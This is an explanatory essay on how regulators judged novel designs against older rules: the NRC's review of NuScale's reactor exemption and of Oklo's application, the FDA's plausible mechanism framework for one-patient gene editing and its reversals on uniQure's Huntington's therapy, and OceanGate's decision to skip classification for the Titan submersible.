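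On September 8, 2016, before NuScale had submitted its application, the NRC staff wrote to the company that it had historically read the criterion as requiring a reactor to become subcritical after an accident and stay so beyond the short term, using only safety-related equipment and allowing for a stuck control rod. NuScale replied in November that its design complied with the regulation as written and needed no exemption.

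Doane (2018), the agency's executive director, sets out both positions most fully in *NuScale Power Exemption Request from 10 CFR Part 50, Appendix A*, a paper informing the NRC's commissioners of the dispute. Each side could draw support from the drafting history. An early draft of the criteria had required systems capable of "making and holding the core subcritical", and the Atomic Energy Commission removed those words before adopting the final version. NuScale took the deletion to mean that the criterion required only enough control to keep the reactor's power within the capacity of its cooling systems.

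The staff explained the deletion differently. Some already licensed plants would have failed the draft requirement. When a main steam line breaks in such a plant, the water cools so quickly that the reactor briefly returns to power, and boron from the emergency system then shuts it down permanently. Westinghouse, which built such reactors, had asked for wording that did not "arbitrarily rule out a short return to criticality". In the staff's view, the commission had allowed only this kind of return to power, which lasts a few minutes.

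Westinghouse's comment supports the staff, since the company asked only for a short return. But the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, set no time limit. It proposed limiting any return to power to avoid undue risk, and argued that "a return to low power" would not compromise public safety. Doane says both comments influenced the final text, but her account doesn't show which one the commission had in mind. The drafters probably never considered a reactor that could run safely at low power for days after an accident, because no such plant existed.

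The staff had better evidence in the surrounding rules, which seemed to be written on the assumption that the reactor would stay off after shutdown. Criterion 34, on removing heat after shutdown, covers heat from fission products and other residual heat but not heat from a continuing chain reaction. The emergency cooling rule has the same limit. The legal definition of safety-related equipment includes equipment that keeps the reactor in a safe shutdown condition, and a 1994 staff policy paper on passive plants had described safe shutdown as including subcriticality.

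Doane writes that the staff also favored its reading because no other NRC regulation addresses a long-term return to power. This reason is weaker, because the gap is a good reason to want a rule on the subject but doesn't show that Criterion 27 is that rule.

She also acknowledges that the lack of explicit wording left the intent open to question. Past practice settled the matter, because the NRC had only ever approved reactors that could stay shut down using safety-related equipment alone. NuScale included an exemption request in its application while maintaining that it didn't need one.

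### The advisory committee's questions

Members of the advisory committee found this arrangement odd. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2018), an uncorrected transcript of a subcommittee meeting that January, records Dennis Bley asking which part of the criterion NuScale wanted an exemption from. He was troubled that the company seemed to be asking for "an exemption to some staff guidance". Derick Botha of NuScale replied that the request was based on the staff's interpretation, which drew on precedent, even though a shutdown requirement was "not in the literal language". The company's regulatory counsel added that NuScale still believed it complied.

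Bley's objection was serious because if an agency can require an exemption from its own interpretation, an applicant who reads only the regulations can't tell which rules its design breaks. NuScale avoided this problem because it had talked to the staff before applying.

The staff had mentioned steam-line breaks as a limited precedent for a reactor returning to power, and another member, Gordon Skillman, supposed that NuScale meant to rely on it. He objected that a sudden, violent cooling was nothing like the slow process in NuScale's design, and Botha agreed that the two events were very different. This weakens any argument that the NRC had already accepted NuScale's kind of event. It also weakens the staff's use of history, since a rule adjusted to allow for steam-line breaks may be a poor guide to a different kind of danger.

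The committee states its official positions only in letters. In its letter of February 2018, it endorsed the staff's proposed method for judging the exemption as reasonable, provided that the staff considered overall risk and calculated it for the whole plant rather than for one module. NuScale's upper estimate for the chance of a return to power was one in a million per module-year. Over 60 years, that is about 1 in 17,000 for one module and about 1 in 1,400 for a plant with 12. An engineer could not have learned which number to use from the wording of Criterion 27 or its drafting history, because the drafters were thinking of plants with one or two large reactors.

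### How the staff judged the exemption

The staff set three technical criteria:

- A return to power must not damage the metal tubes that enclose the fuel, which NuScale had to show by staying within the fuel's design limits.
- The event must be unlikely enough that nobody would expect it during a module's lifetime.
- The added risk at a plant with several modules must not seriously erode the margin between the calculated risk and the NRC's safety goals.

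These go further than NuScale's reading of Criterion 27, which required only that the plant be able to cool the core. So the disagreement over wording mattered in practice, even though the company would have gotten a hearing either way.

How the staff defined the underlying purpose of Criterion 27 mattered just as much. They judged the design by three broad functions: controlling the generation of heat, removing heat and limiting the release of radioactive material. On that view, keeping the reactor subcritical was the usual way to control heat, not an end in itself. If it had been the purpose, NuScale could hardly have argued that its design achieved it. Criterion 27 doesn't specify how general its purpose should be, and a narrower definition could have ended the project or forced a redesign.

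The requirement to protect the fuel is the most reassuring of the three criteria because it doesn't depend on the event being rare. Boeing's estimate of how often its battery cells would vent was too low by a factor of hundreds. If NuScale's probability estimate had been wrong by the same factor, the fuel should still have survived. The design also had physical margin. By NuScale's figures, even the later, more powerful version averages 3.9 kilowatts per foot of fuel rod, compared with roughly 5 to 7 in operating reactors.

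The NRC staff completed its review in August 2020 and supported the exemption. The NRC certified the 50 MWe design, with the exemption, in January 2023.

### The 77 MWe design

None of the 18 exemption requests for NuScale's next design concerns Criterion 27. The company gave the emergency cooling system a supply of boron that dissolves into the water when the system starts, again without power. The NRC staff found that the rods and the added boron together keep the core subcritical for 72 hours after an accident, even if the most effective rod assembly is stuck out of the core, and concluded that the design meets the criterion.

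In that conclusion, the staff described the design as able to "bring the reactor subcritical and cool the core". The criterion mentions only cooling the core, so the finding included the staff's own reading of it. But by 2025 NuScale no longer had to guess at that reading or argue with it. The staff had put it in a letter, which made it an ordinary engineering requirement that engineers could design to without knowing anything more about the staff.

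Boron must be in the core to suppress the chain reaction. As the water boils and condenses during a long cooldown, the condensed water contains little boron and can collect outside the core. If it later flowed in all at once, it could restart the chain reaction. NuScale put holes in the riser, the central column that carries hot water up from the core, to keep the water mixing. The staff left the procedures for recovering safely after such a cooldown to the company that eventually operates the plant.

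The NRC approved the design in May 2025. The design still needed an exemption from Criterion 17, and the reasoning and conditions described earlier come from that review.

### Oklo's application

Oklo, a California company, fared much worse than NuScale when it applied in March 2020 to build the Aurora, a 1.5 MWe reactor in Idaho. The design used heat pipes instead of water for cooling and relied on neutrons that had not been slowed down, so it differed more than NuScale's from the plants on which the General Design Criteria were based. Oklo proposed to show that the worst credible accident would have very small consequences, which would justify a much shorter application and fewer safety systems.

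The NRC denied the application in January 2022 without considering whether the reactor was safe. It said Oklo had repeatedly failed to supply enough information about the Aurora's possible accidents and how the company had classified the plant's safety systems and components. Oklo could apply again.

Oklo's approach depended on those two subjects. A claim that the worst accident is harmless is only as reliable as the search for worse ones, and the classification of equipment depends on the results of that search. NuScale and the staff disagreed about what Criterion 27 meant, but both could examine the same calculation of what would happen if the reactor returned to power. The NRC did not think it had an equivalent analysis for Oklo.

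It is harder to say how much a better understanding of the NRC would have helped Oklo. The Aurora was very small, and its designers may have been right that little could go wrong, but someone who knew the NRC's practice would still have expected its reviewers to want detailed evidence. The NRC asked for more information several times, so Oklo, like NuScale, did not have to work out the staff's expectations alone.

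### Purposes written into the rules

A 2019 law required the NRC to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. The result, Part 53 of its regulations, took effect on April 29, 2026, as an alternative to the older licensing rules.

The version that the NRC proposed in October 2024 makes limiting the release of radioactive material the primary safety function. An applicant then identifies the other functions its design needs, such as controlling the chain reaction or removing heat, and sets criteria for the equipment that performs them. The proposal has no counterpart to Criterion 17 of the General Design Criteria, which requires two power systems. It requires a reliable electricity supply only if the reactor needs electricity to stay safe, so other designs can omit the supply without asking for an exemption.

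Such a rule would largely eliminate NuScale's argument over Criterion 17, because the company would no longer have to work out the purpose of a requirement that didn't fit its design. It would also remove much of the dispute over Criterion 27, since nobody would need to know why the Atomic Energy Commission deleted a phrase half a century ago.

The staff would still have to make the judgments it made after that dispute. Its three criteria for the exemption already resembled a rule based on purposes and risk, and Doane suggested that the review might help with later reactors of other types. To apply the criteria, the staff still had to decide how unlikely an event must be, whether to count risk by module or by plant, and how far to trust NuScale's calculations. Part 53 moves questions like these from the exemption request into the main safety analysis. An applicant therefore has to prove more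 about its own design, though it has less history to interpret. Oklo's application failed for lack of that kind of proof.

This is probably an improvement for unusual designs, because disagreements about accidents and probabilities are at least about the reactor. But a number can look more objective than it is. A new reactor has no operating record, so its risk analysis depends on people having thought of the right failures. Boeing's safety assessment also contained probabilities, but it left out the failure that mattered. Reviewers need to know which assumptions to distrust, and applicants will still want to know which ones reviewers are likely to challenge.

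In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. The order gave the agency nine months to propose the changes and 18 months, until November 2026, to finish them. The order also called for decisions on new reactor applications within 18 months. The staff's review of NuScale's first design took about three and a half years, and the argument over Criterion 27 had started before that.

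With less time to argue, applicants will depend more on knowing in advance what the staff expects. But a wholesale revision of the rules makes past practice less useful for predicting this, at least until the agency has applied the new rules to a few designs. The order also told the NRC to reduce its advisory committee to the minimum the law requires and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on novel or noteworthy issues. NuScale's return to power would presumably have qualified, but only if the staff had recognized it as novel.

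## Gene editing made for one patient

Drug regulators depend mainly on trials in groups of people, because nobody can calculate whether a medicine will help a patient the way the NRC's staff could calculate that a NuScale module would stay cool without electricity. A treatment built for one child's mutation has no such group, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been working since 2025 on what to accept instead. Its regulations already recorded the purpose of the old requirement, an advantage Milwaukee's officials didn't have.

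### What a controlled trial is for

*Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), section 314.126 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, opens with the purpose of studying a drug, which is to distinguish its effect from other influences, such as "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation".

A controlled trial addresses each of these problems. Some patients improve or decline whatever they take, so investigators randomly assign patients to a treated or an untreated group and compare the two. Patients may feel better because they expect to, so the untreated group gets a placebo. A hopeful doctor may score a treated patient too generously, so neither doctors nor patients know who received the drug. Enrolling many patients reduces the risk that a result is due to chance.

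None of this works for a single patient. For some chronic conditions, a doctor can test a drug in one person by alternating it with a placebo. But this only works if the drug's effect wears off, and a gene edit is meant to be permanent. Patients with the same disease usually have different mutations, so an editor built for one may do nothing for the others.

The trial requirement was also written for drugs, but a gene editor is legally a biological product. The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, from adequate and well-controlled investigations, though the FDA may accept one such investigation with confirmatory evidence. Biological products fall under a different statute, section 351 of the Public Health Service Act, which requires them to be "safe, pure, and potent".

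The FDA has long interpreted potency to include effectiveness, as it explains in the draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). In 1972, when it began reviewing the biological products already on the market, it announced that proof of effectiveness would, with limited exceptions, come from controlled investigations as defined for drugs. In 1997, Congress told the agency to minimize the differences between its reviews of drugs and biological products. The trial requirement therefore applies to gene editors largely because of half a century of agency practice, which an applicant could not have inferred from the word "potent".

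### KJ Muldoon

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with a severe deficiency of carbamoyl phosphate synthetase 1 (CPS1), a liver enzyme. The body produces ammonia when it breaks down protein, and CPS1 starts the process that turns ammonia into harmless urea. Without it, ammonia builds up and damages the brain. Doctors restrict protein and give "nitrogen scavengers", drugs that help the body excrete nitrogen by another route, but the lasting remedy is a liver transplant. Mortality in early infancy is about 50 percent, according to *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (Musunuru, Grandinette, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes KJ's treatment.

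KJ had inherited two faulty copies of the CPS1 gene, each with a different mutation. One mutation, called Q335X, had changed a single DNA letter from C to T. This turned the instruction for the enzyme's 335th amino acid into a stop signal, so his cells never finished building the enzyme from that copy. People with one working copy are healthy, so KJ would need only this copy repaired, in a large enough share of his liver cells.

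The team in Philadelphia built a base editor, a protein that changes one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. A short piece of RNA called a guide leads the editor to the matching DNA sequence. KJ's mutation had replaced a C with a T on one strand, so the opposite strand had an A instead of a G. The editor altered the A so that the cell read it as a G, and the cell then replaced the T with a C. The team packed the guide and the RNA instructions for the editor into tiny fat particles, which collect mainly in the liver. Doctors can usually give such particles more than once, unlike the viruses that carry many gene therapies.

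The work took about six months, with some of the steps overlapping:

1. The team put KJ's mutation into cultured human cells and tried different editors and guides until one corrected it efficiently.
2. They treated mice carrying the mutation. The treatment edited 42 percent of the animals' liver cells, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies*.
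3. They searched human cells for "off-target" edits, meaning changes at other places in the genome.
4. They gave the treatment to monkeys to look for toxic effects.
5. They manufactured a batch for KJ.

The tests addressed different hazards. Tests in monkeys could show whether the particles or the editor harmed the body in general. Finding where this guide might cause a mistaken edit in a person required human cells, because a monkey's DNA differs from a human's.

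The FDA allowed KJ's doctors to use the unapproved treatment under expanded access, a set of rules for treating seriously ill patients who have no satisfactory alternative. The agency must find that the possible benefit justifies the risk, and the physician must judge that the product is probably no more dangerous than the disease. The rules don't require substantial evidence that the product works. The FDA gave permission about a week after the team applied. The permission covered only KJ, much as Milwaukee's variances covered only one building, and it did not allow anyone to market the editor.

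KJ received his first infusion in February 2025, when he was almost seven months old. The dose was deliberately low, at 0.1 milligrams of RNA per kilogram of body weight. He tolerated it, so his doctors gave him 0.3 milligrams per kilogram about three weeks later and a third infusion in April. In the seven weeks after the first dose, they were able to increase the protein in his diet and halve his dose of nitrogen scavenger. He also recovered from viral infections, which can cause a dangerous rise in ammonia in children with this disease. Musunuru and colleagues reported no serious adverse events, and KJ went home that June.

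### What one patient cannot show

These results are encouraging and match what the team would have expected if the editor had worked. But the three influences named in the regulation could still explain at least part of the improvement.

A baby is unlikely to respond to a placebo, but biased observation is harder to rule out. KJ's doctors decided how much protein he ate and how much medicine he took, and they knew he had been treated. They might have tried the same changes in untreated children who seemed stable, and some of those children might have coped. Blood ammonia is a more objective measure, but it also depends on diet and medicine. A liver biopsy would have given the most direct evidence, but the doctors considered it too risky, so nobody knows what share of KJ's liver cells carries the correction.

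The 50 percent mortality figure is little help in judging whether the gene editor kept KJ alive, because he had already survived the most dangerous months by the time his treatment was ready.

Treating one patient also provides very little evidence about the risk of harm. If a treatment seriously injured 90 percent of the people who received it, one patient in ten would still avoid serious injury. Even if ten patients were treated and none was seriously injured, the true risk could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

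Regulators can grant expanded access while these doubts remain, because they are judging whether the possible benefit justifies the risk for one dying child. A company has to show that a treatment works before it can sell it to other families.

### The plausible mechanism approach

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, first hinted at a new approach in April 2025, as Mondaq's *FDA Outlines Plausible Mechanism Approval Pathway for Personalized Therapies* recounts. Patient advocates and companies had complained that existing routes were too inflexible for individualized treatments. That November, Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's center for biological products, described a "plausible mechanism" pathway in the New England Journal of Medicine, using KJ's treatment as an example. Under their proposal, a developer could move toward approval after succeeding with several patients in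 a row, each given a different bespoke treatment.

On February 23, 2026, the agency issued a fuller version as draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. It covers gene editing and RNA-based treatments such as antisense oligonucleotides, short strands that change how a cell uses a gene's instructions. The left column of this table lists the criteria from the FDA's announcement and the follow-up that Fierce Biotech describes. The right column is an interpretation of how each one makes up for the missing trial.

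| Evidence the FDA wants | What it replaces |
|---|---|
| An identified genetic, cellular or molecular cause | Selecting patients by diagnosis: people with different mutations can count as having the same problem |
| A treatment that acts on that cause or a step close to it | Part of the statistical proof: there is already good reason to expect a benefit |
| Well-characterized records of untreated patients | The control group |
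| Confirmation that the treatment reached or edited its target | Part of the work of random assignment: it ties the outcome to the treatment |
| Better clinical outcomes or disease course, or a change in a biomarker established to predict benefit | Nothing: an ordinary trial measures this too |
| Results strong enough to exclude chance | Large numbers of patients |
| Safety data collected after approval | Part of the longer and larger search for harm |

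Nothing in the list substitutes for a placebo or for keeping doctors unaware of who received the treatment. That matters little if the outcome is an infant's survival, but much more if parents are scoring an older child's behavior after a treatment they have hoped for for years.

The framework is a nonbinding draft, so its legal effect is modest, although Prasad called it a "revolutionary advance in regulatory science". McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*, a law firm's summary, points out that the FDA is not creating a new approval pathway and that developers must still meet existing statutory standards. Like the NRC with Criterion 27, the FDA is keeping the requirement and reconsidering what can satisfy it.

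### Why a known mechanism counts as evidence

The statistical reason, according to the FDA's draft on substantial evidence, is that the chance of wrongly concluding that a drug works depends partly on how likely it was to work before anyone ran the trial.

The table shows how often a positive result would be wrong under different assumptions, for a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting a treatment that works. The middle column is the chance that a useless treatment passes the study, which the FDA commonly limits to 2.5 percent.

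| Chance the treatment works, before the study | Chance a useless treatment passes | Share of positive results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 60% | 10% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% |

If the mechanism raises the starting probability to 60 percent, the FDA can accept a much looser study and still make fewer mistakes than it would with an ordinary treatment that is unlikely to work. This is the best argument for the framework. But if everyone has overestimated the mechanism and the true figure is 10 percent, the looser study is wrong more often than right.

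Treatments with plausible mechanisms have failed before. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predicted sudden death. When researchers later ran a large controlled trial, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. The case for repairing a mutation known to cause a disease is much stronger, since the heart drugs acted on a warning sign that might not have been the cause of death. But the edit must still reach enough cells, early enough, without damaging something else.

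### One application for many mutations

Requiring a separate approval for every mutation would be impractical even if the FDA asked for less evidence. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's biologics center before Prasad, joked in 2024 about the billions of DNA letters that can go wrong: "I don't think we can have three billion visits to the FDA a year" (BioSpace, *Plug-and-play gene therapy*).

The February draft allows developers to submit a single application for products that target different mutations in one gene, and to test them in a single trial. The FDA may later let them add versions for mutations that nobody in the trial had, if the evidence for the mechanism is strong enough.

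Pooling patients makes the results much more informative, although how much depends on the disease. If half of comparable untreated children would die, the chance of six treated children all surviving by luck is 1 in 64, or 1.6 percent, which is below the usual 2.5 percent limit. If 90 percent would survive without treatment, it would take 36 survivors in a row to pass the same test. Developers therefore need good records of untreated patients, because if they have the background survival rate wrong, they will also misjudge how many patients are enough.

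On October 27, 2026, the agency released a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, on applying for a license and managing a product afterward. It introduces the "individualized feature space", which defines how far versions of a product may vary and still belong to the same set. Analysts at BMO Capital Markets, quoted in BioSpace, took this to mean that each added version would need predictable safety and activity.

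That will be easier to show for some hazards than for others. Marks estimated that editors for different liver conditions could be "99.9% identical", which is a good reason not to repeat every manufacturing and toxicity test. But the guide changes, and it determines where the editor acts. Two nearly identical products could have entirely different off-target edits, and one might correct its target much less efficiently than the other. A developer would therefore still need to show that each new version corrects its target mutation, and to search again for off-target edits in human cells.

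Comments on the October draft were due by November 27, 2026. No product appears to have been approved under the framework yet. According to BioSpace, products in development at Beam Therapeutics and Prime Medicine could benefit from it.

### Objections to the framework

Most of the scientific objections concern the comparison with untreated patients. The FDA itself warns that studies using an outside comparison group "often have a high potential for bias". It says they can support effectiveness when six conditions hold:

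- The course of the untreated disease is well defined.
- The outside patients closely resemble the treated ones.
- Other treatments that affect the outcome are very similar in both groups.
- The outcome is objective and meaningful, and measured comparably.
- Observation starts at a comparable point.
- The effect is too large for bias to explain fully.

A disease like KJ's satisfies some of these conditions better than others. Death and blood ammonia are objective outcomes, and severe CPS1 deficiency has a fairly well-known course. But a child selected for an experimental treatment gets months of close attention from specialists, which many children in older records did not get. Starting observation at a comparable point is also difficult, because only children who live long enough for their editor to be ready can receive it. A developer can reduce that problem by comparing treated children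 with untreated children who reached the same age in similar health, although a very rare disease may have few such children.

Supporters can fairly reply that the alternative is often no evidence. No company will run a randomized trial for a mutation that one child has, and requiring one would leave such children dependent on expanded access, where a success doesn't lead to a product. This argument is weaker for diseases with enough patients for a small randomized trial. The FDA restricts the framework to cases where such trials aren't feasible, so a lot will depend on how strictly it judges feasibility.

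Follow-up is another weak point, because an off-target edit might take years to cause cancer and nobody knows whether a correction made in infancy will last as the liver grows. The FDA plans to gather data after approval, and an official told Fierce Biotech that the agency may withdraw a product that turns out less safe or effective than expected. Withdrawal would protect later patients, but it would not reverse the edit in anyone already treated. Early patients therefore bear a risk that people taking an ordinary pill can avoid by stopping it.

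The framework also leaves much to officials' judgment. Records of untreated patients can serve as a control if they allow the treatment's effect to be "reasonably distinguished". Results must also rule out chance, but Fierce Biotech notes that the agency gave no details on this requirement. The same official said the FDA would have to take treatments "on a case-by-case basis". In BioSpace's *FDA's Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments*, Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, said the February draft did not expand much on the November article, though she thought this was true of most guidance.

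The agency probably can't avoid this, because no fixed number would suit every disease, as the example of six patients and 36 shows. Developers at least know from the list of elements what the argument will be about, and they can meet FDA staff early to ask what a particular disease would need. The value of such an agreement depends on whether the agency keeps to it.

### uniQure's comparison group

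The biotechnology company uniQure thought it had one. Its gene therapy, AMT-130, is for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder that gradually destroys movement and thinking. Surgeons deliver it directly into the brain. Every patient gets the same product, so it is not an individualized treatment, but its evidence also relied on an outside comparison group.

In the American study, uniQure (2026) randomly assigned 16 patients to one of two doses and 10 to an imitation operation. For the first 12 months, patients did not know which they had received. After that, the company followed the treated patients openly. A European study treated 13 more people and had no control group. To judge the longer-term results, uniQure compared its patients with people in Enroll-HD, a database that tracks the course of the disease. It matched them by propensity score, a statistical estimate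 of how closely a person's recorded characteristics resemble those of the treated group. The company says the FDA had agreed that this comparison, under an analysis plan fixed in advance, might be the main basis for an application.

In September 2025, uniQure reported that the disease had progressed 75 percent more slowly over three years in treated patients than in the comparison group. Five weeks later, according to the company, the FDA said it "no longer agrees" that the data were adequate as the primary evidence. The agency wanted another trial with imitation surgery before it would consider approval. BioSpace's *UniQure plans Q3 submission for Huntington’s gene therapy after FDA reverses course* reports that many experts and patient groups considered such a trial unethical because it would put sick people through an operation that couldn't help them.

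Makary gave a version of the agency's case on television in February 2026. He described an unnamed product that researchers had delivered through a hole in the skull and said that "at the end of the randomization period, it was found no benefit". Observers widely assumed he meant AMT-130. The criticism has some force, because the randomized year was the only part of the study that protected against all three of the influences in section 314.126. People who volunteer for brain surgery may also differ from people in a database in unrecorded ways that matching can't correct for. But Huntington's progresses slowly, so one year with 26 patients could easily miss a real benefit.

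The FDA was defending the need for a randomized trial of uniQure's Huntington's treatment in the same month that its two leaders proposed relying on records of untreated patients for treatments like KJ's. The positions are compatible because Huntington's has enough patients for a randomized trial, and its symptoms are harder to measure objectively than ammonia in the blood. So a scientist could have predicted that the FDA might doubt uniQure's evidence, but not that it would do so after agreeing to the plan.

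Makary was forced out in May 2026, and Prasad had left by June. That month, uniQure announced that the FDA would now accept the three-year analysis as the main basis for accelerated approval, which allows earlier approval for serious diseases while a company runs a confirmatory trial. Neither the data nor the regulation had changed since November, so the reason for the reversal seems to lie inside the agency, as with the FAA's change of route for air taxis. But the order of events doesn't prove that the departures caused the reversal. BioSpace reports that the FDA had also reversed earlier guidance to other companies, including Capricor and Biohaven.

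Knowledge of individual officials would have helped uniQure, but only for a few months at a time. The idea behind the plausible mechanism framework has lasted longer. Marks outlined it in 2024, Prasad turned it into a draft, and Karim Mikhail, who now runs the biologics center, has extended it. A developer who planned around the biological reasoning would have had to adjust less than one who planned around any of the three directors.

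The company applied on September 2, 2026. Later that month it released four-year results that analysts at the investment bank Stifel called "weaker than expected", according to BioSpace's *UniQure snags May Day decision date for Huntington's gene therapy*. Those results make the FDA's caution in November look more reasonable than it did at first, though they don't justify the way the agency changed course. In November 2026 the FDA accepted the application for priority review and said it tentatively planned to consult an advisory committee.

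The confirmatory trial will randomly assign about 200 patients to AMT-130 or standard care and measure their ability to manage everyday tasks over three years. Random assignment should remove the doubts about the database. But without imitation surgery, patients will know whether they had the operation, so placebo effects and biased observation could still influence the scores. The company expected to begin screening patients by the end of 2026, so the full results can't arrive before about 2030. The FDA's decision is due by May 1, 2027.

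## The Titan submersible

uniQure had an agreement with its regulator and lost it. OceanGate, a company in Washington state, stopped trying to get one. It built a submersible called Titan around a carbon-fiber hull, a novel choice for taking people to such depths, and sold places on dives to the wreck of the Titanic. No outside body with the power to refuse the vessel ever reviewed it. On June 18, 2023, the hull imploded, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was also OceanGate's chief executive.

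### A hull without a standard

The wreck lies about 3,800 meters (12,500 feet) down, where the pressure is more than 5,500 pounds per square inch. Deep-diving submersibles typically have spherical hulls of steel or titanium, because a sphere distributes the stress evenly, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. Titan's hull was a carbon-fiber cylinder with walls 5 inches thick, a titanium ring glued to each end, and a titanium dome bolted to each ring.

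Rush chose carbon fiber largely because it is light. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) records that he expected a light vessel to need less buoyancy, carry more people and launch from many kinds of ship. Titan held five people, while none of the nine other submersibles that could reach 4,000 meters held more than three.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has published safety standards for crewed pressure vessels since 1977, but no recognized standard specifically covers carbon-fiber submersible hulls. The US Coast Guard inspects small passenger vessels under rules written mainly for surface craft, and it acknowledged in its 1993 guidance that many of those rules didn't suit submersibles.

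The shipping industry handles such gaps through classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, which are nongovernmental organizations that set standards for ships. To "class" a vessel, a society reviews the plans before and during construction, witnesses the critical tests, surveys the vessel and returns for periodic checks. The societies also have a process for proving new technology. For Titan, that would probably have meant agreeing on tests of both the material and the manufacturing method, since carbon fiber's strength depends heavily on how a builder lays and cures it.

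OceanGate originally planned to have Titan classed but dropped the plan in 2018. Former employees told investigators that Rush thought the process would take too long and that he was under pressure for money.

### OceanGate's argument and the replies

OceanGate defended its decision in *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019), a post on its website. In a passage quoted by the Washington Examiner, it said that classification societies would consider new designs but often had "a multi-year approval cycle due to a lack of pre-existing standards". The complaint was reasonable, since Joby waited more than five years for the FAA to finish the criteria for its air taxi, and a small company might not survive such a delay. Even Jason Neubauer, who led the Coast Guard's investigation of the accident, called for "clear options for operators who are exploring new concepts", as quoted in the BBC's *Titan implosion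 that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report*.

OceanGate also argued that most accidents come from how people operate a vessel, not from its hull design. It said classing "is not sufficient to ensure safety" because a surveyor who visits once a year can't make a crew follow its procedures.

Finally, OceanGate proposed to keep checking the hull during dives instead of proving beforehand that it was strong enough. Sensors on the hull would detect the sound of cracking and measure how far the material deformed. OceanGate claimed that this system would warn the pilot early enough "to arrest the descent and safely return to surface".

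The argument about operations is the weakest of the three. Classing may be necessary even if it is not sufficient. If hulls rarely fail on vessels that have passed an independent review, the review may be part of the reason. The record of those vessels is therefore poor evidence about an unreviewed hull made of a new material.

Specialists had raised the issue before the post appeared. At a conference in February 2018, members of the Marine Technology Society's submarine committee decided to write to Rush. In their draft letter (Marine Technology Society, 2018), they expressed "unanimous concern" about Titan, warned that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could have catastrophic results, and stressed the importance of following class rules. They closed by asking the company to confirm that it could see the benefit of investing in accepted safety guidelines.

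Accounts differ on whether the letter was sent. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OceanGate was warned of potential 'catastrophic' problems with Titanic mission*, a reprinted New York Times article, says that the committee sent it and that more than three dozen people signed it. The Marine Technology Society's *Message from MTS Leadership* says the committee never signed or sent it. The NTSB found that the society never formally sent the letter but that Rush received it anyway. One signatory testified to discussing classification with Rush, who called it "too expensive" and "not doable".

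This does not mean that carbon fiber was bound to fail. In IMarEST's *Titan tragedy investigation set to change industry*, an engineer named Cianni cites 30-foot carbon-fiber vehicles, all uncrewed, that have operated underwater for thousands of hours. He thinks that failing fast and trying again can work at sea if professional engineers use generous safety factors and involve a classification society.

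### What OceanGate's own tests showed

OceanGate built two full-size hulls and tested several one-third-scale models. A model with the same proportions and material as a full-size hull should fail at about the same pressure, so the models were a fair check on the calculations. The depths below come from the NTSB.

| Hull or model | Calculated implosion depth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First design, model | 13,200 meters | Imploded at about 4,200 meters |
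| First design, full size | 13,200 meters | Dived to 4,000 meters; cracked by June 2019 |
| Second design, first model | 7,500 meters | Imploded at 2,800 meters |
| Second design, second model | 7,500 meters | OceanGate stopped the test at 2,500 meters because the model was about to fail |
| Second design, full size | 7,500 meters | Survived a pressure test to 4,200 meters; imploded on a dive at about 3,363 meters |

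The models failed at roughly a third of the calculated depth. The calculations assumed perfectly shaped cylinders with perfectly aligned fibers, but both models of the second design had wrinkles in the carbon fiber. OceanGate responded by building the final cylinder with a new method, in five layers, each about an inch thick, curing each one in a pressurized oven before gluing on the next. It never tested a model made this way, and the first cylinder it built with this method carried passengers.

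OceanGate originally wanted a hull that would last 10,000 dives and be rated for 6,000 meters with a safety factor of 2.25, which implies a failure depth of 13,500 meters. The pressure test on the finished hull went only 9 percent deeper than the Titanic, because going further might have deformed the forward dome. The hull, which reached the Titanic 13 times, may have been stronger than the test could show, but nobody had established by how much or how many dives it would last.

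After the accident, the NTSB examined pieces that OceanGate had trimmed from the cylinder. The new method had not eliminated the wrinkles, and workers had ground some of them flat, cutting through fibers. The carbon fiber also had pores, and the glue had gaps. The largest gaps were between the first and second layers and between the third and fourth, the same two places where investigators found that the hull had separated.

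### The bang on dive 80

On July 15, 2022, as Titan returned from the wreck on its 80th dive, people inside it and in a nearby boat heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of noise and a sudden jump in strain, a measure of how far the hull had deformed. Staff and clients were told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

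OceanGate had plotted the strain against time, which made dives hard to compare. The NTSB plotted the same readings against depth. Before the bang, strain had risen in a straight line as the pressure increased. On the next three dives, the lines from some sensors curved near the surface and were straight further down. Investigators concluded that layers of the cylinder had probably separated. The separated layers moved differently near the surface, but the pressure at depth made them behave much like an intact wall.

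The acoustic alarm never went off. It was set to show a yellow warning after 30 cracking sounds in a dive and a red one after 50, thresholds that OceanGate had taken from earlier hulls and models. Those hulls and models had been made differently and had different flaws, so there was no reason to expect the new hull to sound the same as it weakened. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that OceanGate had never tested whether the alarm would consistently give enough warning to surface. OceanGate used the alarm as a substitute for classification, but the alarm needed the same destructive tests that the company had skipped.

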